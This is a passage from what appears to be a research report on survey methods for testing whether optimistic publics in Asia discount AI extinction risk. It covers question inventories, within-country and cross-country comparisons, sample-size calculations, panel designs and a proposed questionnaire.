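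### Two inventories of survey questions

AI SHARE (the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange) is one of two large collections that researchers can search for questions the main surveys missed. The Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University in the United States built it. In April 2025, Dreksler and colleagues reported that it held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies carried out between 2014 and 2023, and that the lab was still adding to it. They describe its surveys as coming from around the world, but a researcher would have to search it country by country to see how much it holds on Asia.

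Ready Research groups the questions in its collection by meaning. Besides the two small groups on extinction alone, a broader group covers concern about extinction or catastrophic risk, with 13 questions from three organisations in ten countries. By comparison, the group on how AI makes people feel has 161 questions from 37 countries.

The collection's overview gives the number of countries in each group but doesn't name them. The group of ten may be Deltapoll's nine countries plus Australia. If so, it includes Japan, Singapore and South Korea but not India, and it adds no Asian survey to the one already known.

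The overview also gives average agreement of 54% and 28% for the two groups on extinction, and 49% for the broader one. These averages combine questions with different wordings, so they are useful for finding surveys but not for measuring opinion.

### Comparing optimists with other people in one country

The best test is to compare the share of optimists who worry about extinction with the share of other people in the same country who do. The numbers in this table are invented.

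| | Worried about extinction | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 320 (40%) | 480 (60%) | 800 |
| Everyone else | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 200 |
| Total | 420 (42%) | 580 (58%) | 1,000 |

In this country, 40% of optimists are worried, compared with 50% of other people, so a commentator who assumed that any given optimist was not worried would often be wrong. Optimists still make up 320 of the 420 worried people, or 76%.

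A single comparison therefore shows whether optimists worry less than other people and whether most optimists worry little. The claim that optimistic publics discount the risk holds only if both are true.

| Optimists who are worried | Other people who are worried | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Strong support: most optimists discount the risk, and optimism is a good guide to who does |
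| 40% | 50% | Support only for the weaker claim that optimists are somewhat less worried |
| 10% | 10% | The public discounts the risk, but optimism does not show who does |
| 50% | 50% or less | The claim is false for this country |

The analyst should run the comparison three times, measuring discounting by probability, by worry and by priority, because the results could differ.

Education could hide an effect of optimism. Sagun Trajano and colleagues found that better-educated Singaporeans were more likely to recognise both AI's benefits and its potential for harm. If education makes people both more hopeful and more worried, optimists will look more worried than their optimism alone would make them. Comparing people with the same level of education would remove this effect and show more clearly whether hope reduces fear. But for someone who only wants to know whether Singapore's optimists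 discount the risk, a comparison that doesn't adjust for education is the right one, because it describes those optimists with the education they actually have.

### How many people the comparison needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that does not exist. With simple random sampling, where everyone in the country has the same chance of selection, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

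*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true shares of worried people in the two groups. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and set the 5% and 80% limits. For shares of 40% and 50%, the formula gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384.2,

so the survey needs 385 people in each group.

A sample of 1,000 people would easily be large enough if half of them were optimists. If 80% are optimists, the other group has only 200 people, about half the number needed. The 800 optimists partly make up for this, but the chance of detecting a 10-point gap still falls to about 72%. A survey that found a 10-point gap would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 points, which is trivial, to about 18, which is large.

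If 80% of respondents are optimists, the pollster would need a sample of 1,925 to interview 385 people who are not. However, a sample of just over 1,200 would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, because it would include so many optimists. Ipsos' yearly samples of about 500 people in Singapore and in South Korea would each give a 43% chance, so failing to find a gap in them would be very weak evidence that there is none.

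Most surveys are also less precise than simple random samples of the same size, because pollsters give extra weight to groups that are hard to reach. If weighting increases the variance by half, a survey of 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of about 670, and its chance of detecting the gap falls to about 55%.

The shortage is worse for comparisons between optimists and outright pessimists. In the Google survey, only 11% of South Koreans, 12% of Singaporeans, 14% of Indians and 15% of Japanese thought society was unlikely to benefit from AI. A national sample of 1,000 would include 110 to 150 such people.

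One solution is to compare strong optimists with mild ones. In the same survey, 42% of Indians thought society "very likely" to benefit and 38% "somewhat likely", so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 420 strong optimists and 380 mild ones. If optimism reduces fear of extinction, the strong optimists should be less worried than the mild ones. The comparison is harder in South Korea because only 21% chose "very likely", while 62% chose "somewhat likely".

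Some existing samples are large enough to compare optimists with pessimists. Dreksler and colleagues report that 34% of Deltapoll's 1,126 American respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 49% thought the opposite, or about 380 optimists and 550 pessimists.

The survey of elite Chinese students had 1,028 respondents, 80% of them optimists, which is almost exactly the case worked out here. But a 10-point gap would be easier to detect in this survey because only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race. For example, if 15% of the optimists and 25% of the others agreed, the survey would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference. The original data could therefore show whether optimism predicted a lack of concern among these students.

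### Repeating the comparison in several countries

A comparison within one country cannot explain a difference between Asia and the West. Analysts need to make the same comparison in several countries and work out how much of the gap between those countries optimism accounts for. The following example uses two invented countries.

| | Asian country | Western country |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are optimists | 80% | 40% |
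| Optimists who are worried | 40% | 55% |
| Other people who are worried | 50% | 65% |
| Everyone who is worried | 42% | 61% |

In both countries, optimists are 10 points less worried than other people, and the Asian country, which is more optimistic, is 19 points less worried overall. If it had as few optimists as the Western country, worry there would rise from 42% to 46%, so optimism accounts for 4 of the 19 points. The other 15 come from Asians being less worried than Westerners with the same outlook, perhaps because of trust in government, less news about extinction, or a different way of answering surveys.

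The claim would gain support if optimists were clearly less worried than other people in most of the Asian countries, and if differences in optimism accounted for most of the gap in worry between Asia and the West. If optimism accounted for only a small part of that gap, as in the example, the claim would not explain it. If Asian optimists were as worried as Western pessimists, optimism would not be evidence that a public is unconcerned.

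Melbourne Business School found that people in emerging economies viewed AI more favourably even after controlling for age and education. An analysis of views on extinction risk should control for them too. Otherwise, a young, educated online sample from India might differ from an older American one because of age or education rather than nationality.

Comparing countries provides weaker evidence than comparing people within one country, because the result depends on translation and on how people in each country use an answer scale. It also requires larger samples. To detect a 10-point difference between two countries in the gap between optimists and others, a survey needs about 770 optimists and 770 others in each country, or more than 3,000 people in all. Each group must be twice as large as in a single-country test because the result combines the sampling errors of four groups instead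 of two.

### Following the same people over time

A third test would be to interview the same people twice, perhaps a year apart, and see whether those who became more hopeful about AI also became less worried about extinction. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of lasting traits, such as an anxious temperament or a habit of agreeing with every statement.

If worry fell more among people whose hopes had risen than among people whose hopes had not changed, that would support the idea that hope reduces worry. If worry changed by the same amount in both groups, that would count against the idea. If worry rose among people who had become more hopeful, that would suggest they had come to see AI as more powerful. Two interviews with each person would not show which change came first, since someone might become hopeful because she had stopped worrying. A third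 interview would help establish the order.

Despite these advantages, the test is less useful for judging the claim about Asian publics. It shows how optimism about AI and concern about extinction change together, but the claim is about how much weight optimists give to extinction now. If optimists have been calm about extinction for years, both attitudes may change too little to reveal a connection.

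A survey that interviews the same people twice, a year apart, needs many respondents because few people change their minds in that time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 respondents are not optimists at the first interview, and 60 of those 200 are optimists by the second. The margin of error for a percentage based on those 60 people is about 13 points. Longer rating scales for hopes and worries would help, because analysts could then use smaller changes of opinion.

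Surveys that interview different people each time cannot show whether optimists became worried. Japan's communications ministry found that more people saw each listed danger of AI as a risk than a year earlier. But the share answering "don't know" also fell, from 20–22% to 10–13%, depending on the danger, so some of the increase may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

Dreksler and colleagues say that data tracking public opinion on AI over time are lacking, and they call for governments and research institutions to fund them. But they cite a regular YouGov survey in which the share of British workers worried about the automation of their own type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025. A similar regular survey about extinction in South Korea or India would show whether national opinion was changing, but only repeated interviews with the same people would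 show which of them had changed their minds.

### A questionnaire that would fill the gap

Seven short questions would be enough for the first two tests, and asking the same people again would allow the third. Every question except the first should offer "don't know" as an answer.

| What it measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Before today, how much had you heard or read about AI? | A lot; a little; nothing at all |
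| Benefits | Leaving aside any harm, how much good do you expect AI to do over the next 20 years? | A great deal; a fair amount; a little; none |
| Other harm | Leaving aside any good and the possibility of human extinction, how much harm do you expect AI to do over the next 20 years? | A great deal; a fair amount; a little; none |
| Power | When, if ever, do you expect AI to be better than people at almost every task? | Within 10 years; in 10 to 30 years; later; never |
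| Probability | How likely is it that AI will cause the death of all humans by 2100? | No chance; less than 1 in 1,000; 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100; 1 in 100 to 1 in 10; 1 in 10 to 1 in 2; more than 1 in 2 |
| Worry | How worried are you, if at all, that AI could cause the death of all humans? | Very; somewhat; not very; not at all |
| Priority | Rank these dangers by how hard governments should work to prevent them: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, human extinction from AI. | A ranking from first to fourth |

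The questions on good and harm are separate because many people think either could happen. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries including South Korea and India, the most common view was that AI's overall effect could be positive or negative, depending on what happens. If asked only whether AI will do more good than harm, these people would have to predict one outcome.

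Surveys also need separate questions about probability and worry. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 Germans rated statements about AI in ten years' time on scales from −100 to +100. They thought it fairly unlikely that AI will decide about our death (−33) and fairly likely that it will lead to personal loneliness (26), but they rated the risk of the first higher (51 against 40). An analyst with only the likelihood ratings would have wrongly concluded that loneliness concerned them more.

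The probability question uses unequal ranges because a scale of whole percentages cannot distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from zero, and someone who gives that answer may still take the danger seriously. But respondents who see several tiny probabilities listed may infer that a tiny answer is sensible. The pollster could check for this by giving a random half of the sample a plain scale from 0 to 100%.

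To measure priority, researchers could instead ask a random half of respondents whether they support the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which would allow comparison with earlier polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites two polls that used the exact wording, in which 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The gap shows that polls with identical wording can still get different results because their samples differ.

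Brauner and colleagues allow other researchers to translate and adapt their statements, including the one that AI "destroys humanity", if they cite the work. Researchers could add that statement to a survey in Asia and compare the answers with those of the German public.

Translators would need to take care with words for emotions. In the 2025 Google survey, 35% of Japanese respondents but only 11% of South Koreans chose "excited" to describe how they felt about AI in five years' time. In Ipsos' own survey that spring, South Koreans were much more likely than Japanese people to agree that AI products excite them. The questions were different, and the Google survey let people choose only three emotions from a list, but the translated words may also have differed in strength. Before the survey begins, a second translator should translate each question back into English, and interviewers should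 ask a few people in each country what they think it means.

People who have just described the good that AI will do may find it harder to say that it could kill everyone, so a randomly chosen half of the respondents should answer the extinction questions before the question about benefits.

A survey of about 2,000 people in each of Japan, South Korea and Singapore would include roughly 385 non-optimists per country, even where 80% of people are hopeful. India would need a larger national sample, because only 46% of the Indians Pew interviewed had heard or read anything about AI. A pollster would have to interview about 4,200 people there to find 1,925 who had heard or read about AI and compare the optimists among them with the rest.

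Before looking at the results, the researchers should state publicly which answers they will count as optimism and which as discounting. Otherwise, they could try several definitions and report only the one that gives the most striking gap. They should also release the respondent-level file, with identifying details removed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* links to an open dataset from its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI, so publishing such a file is practical.
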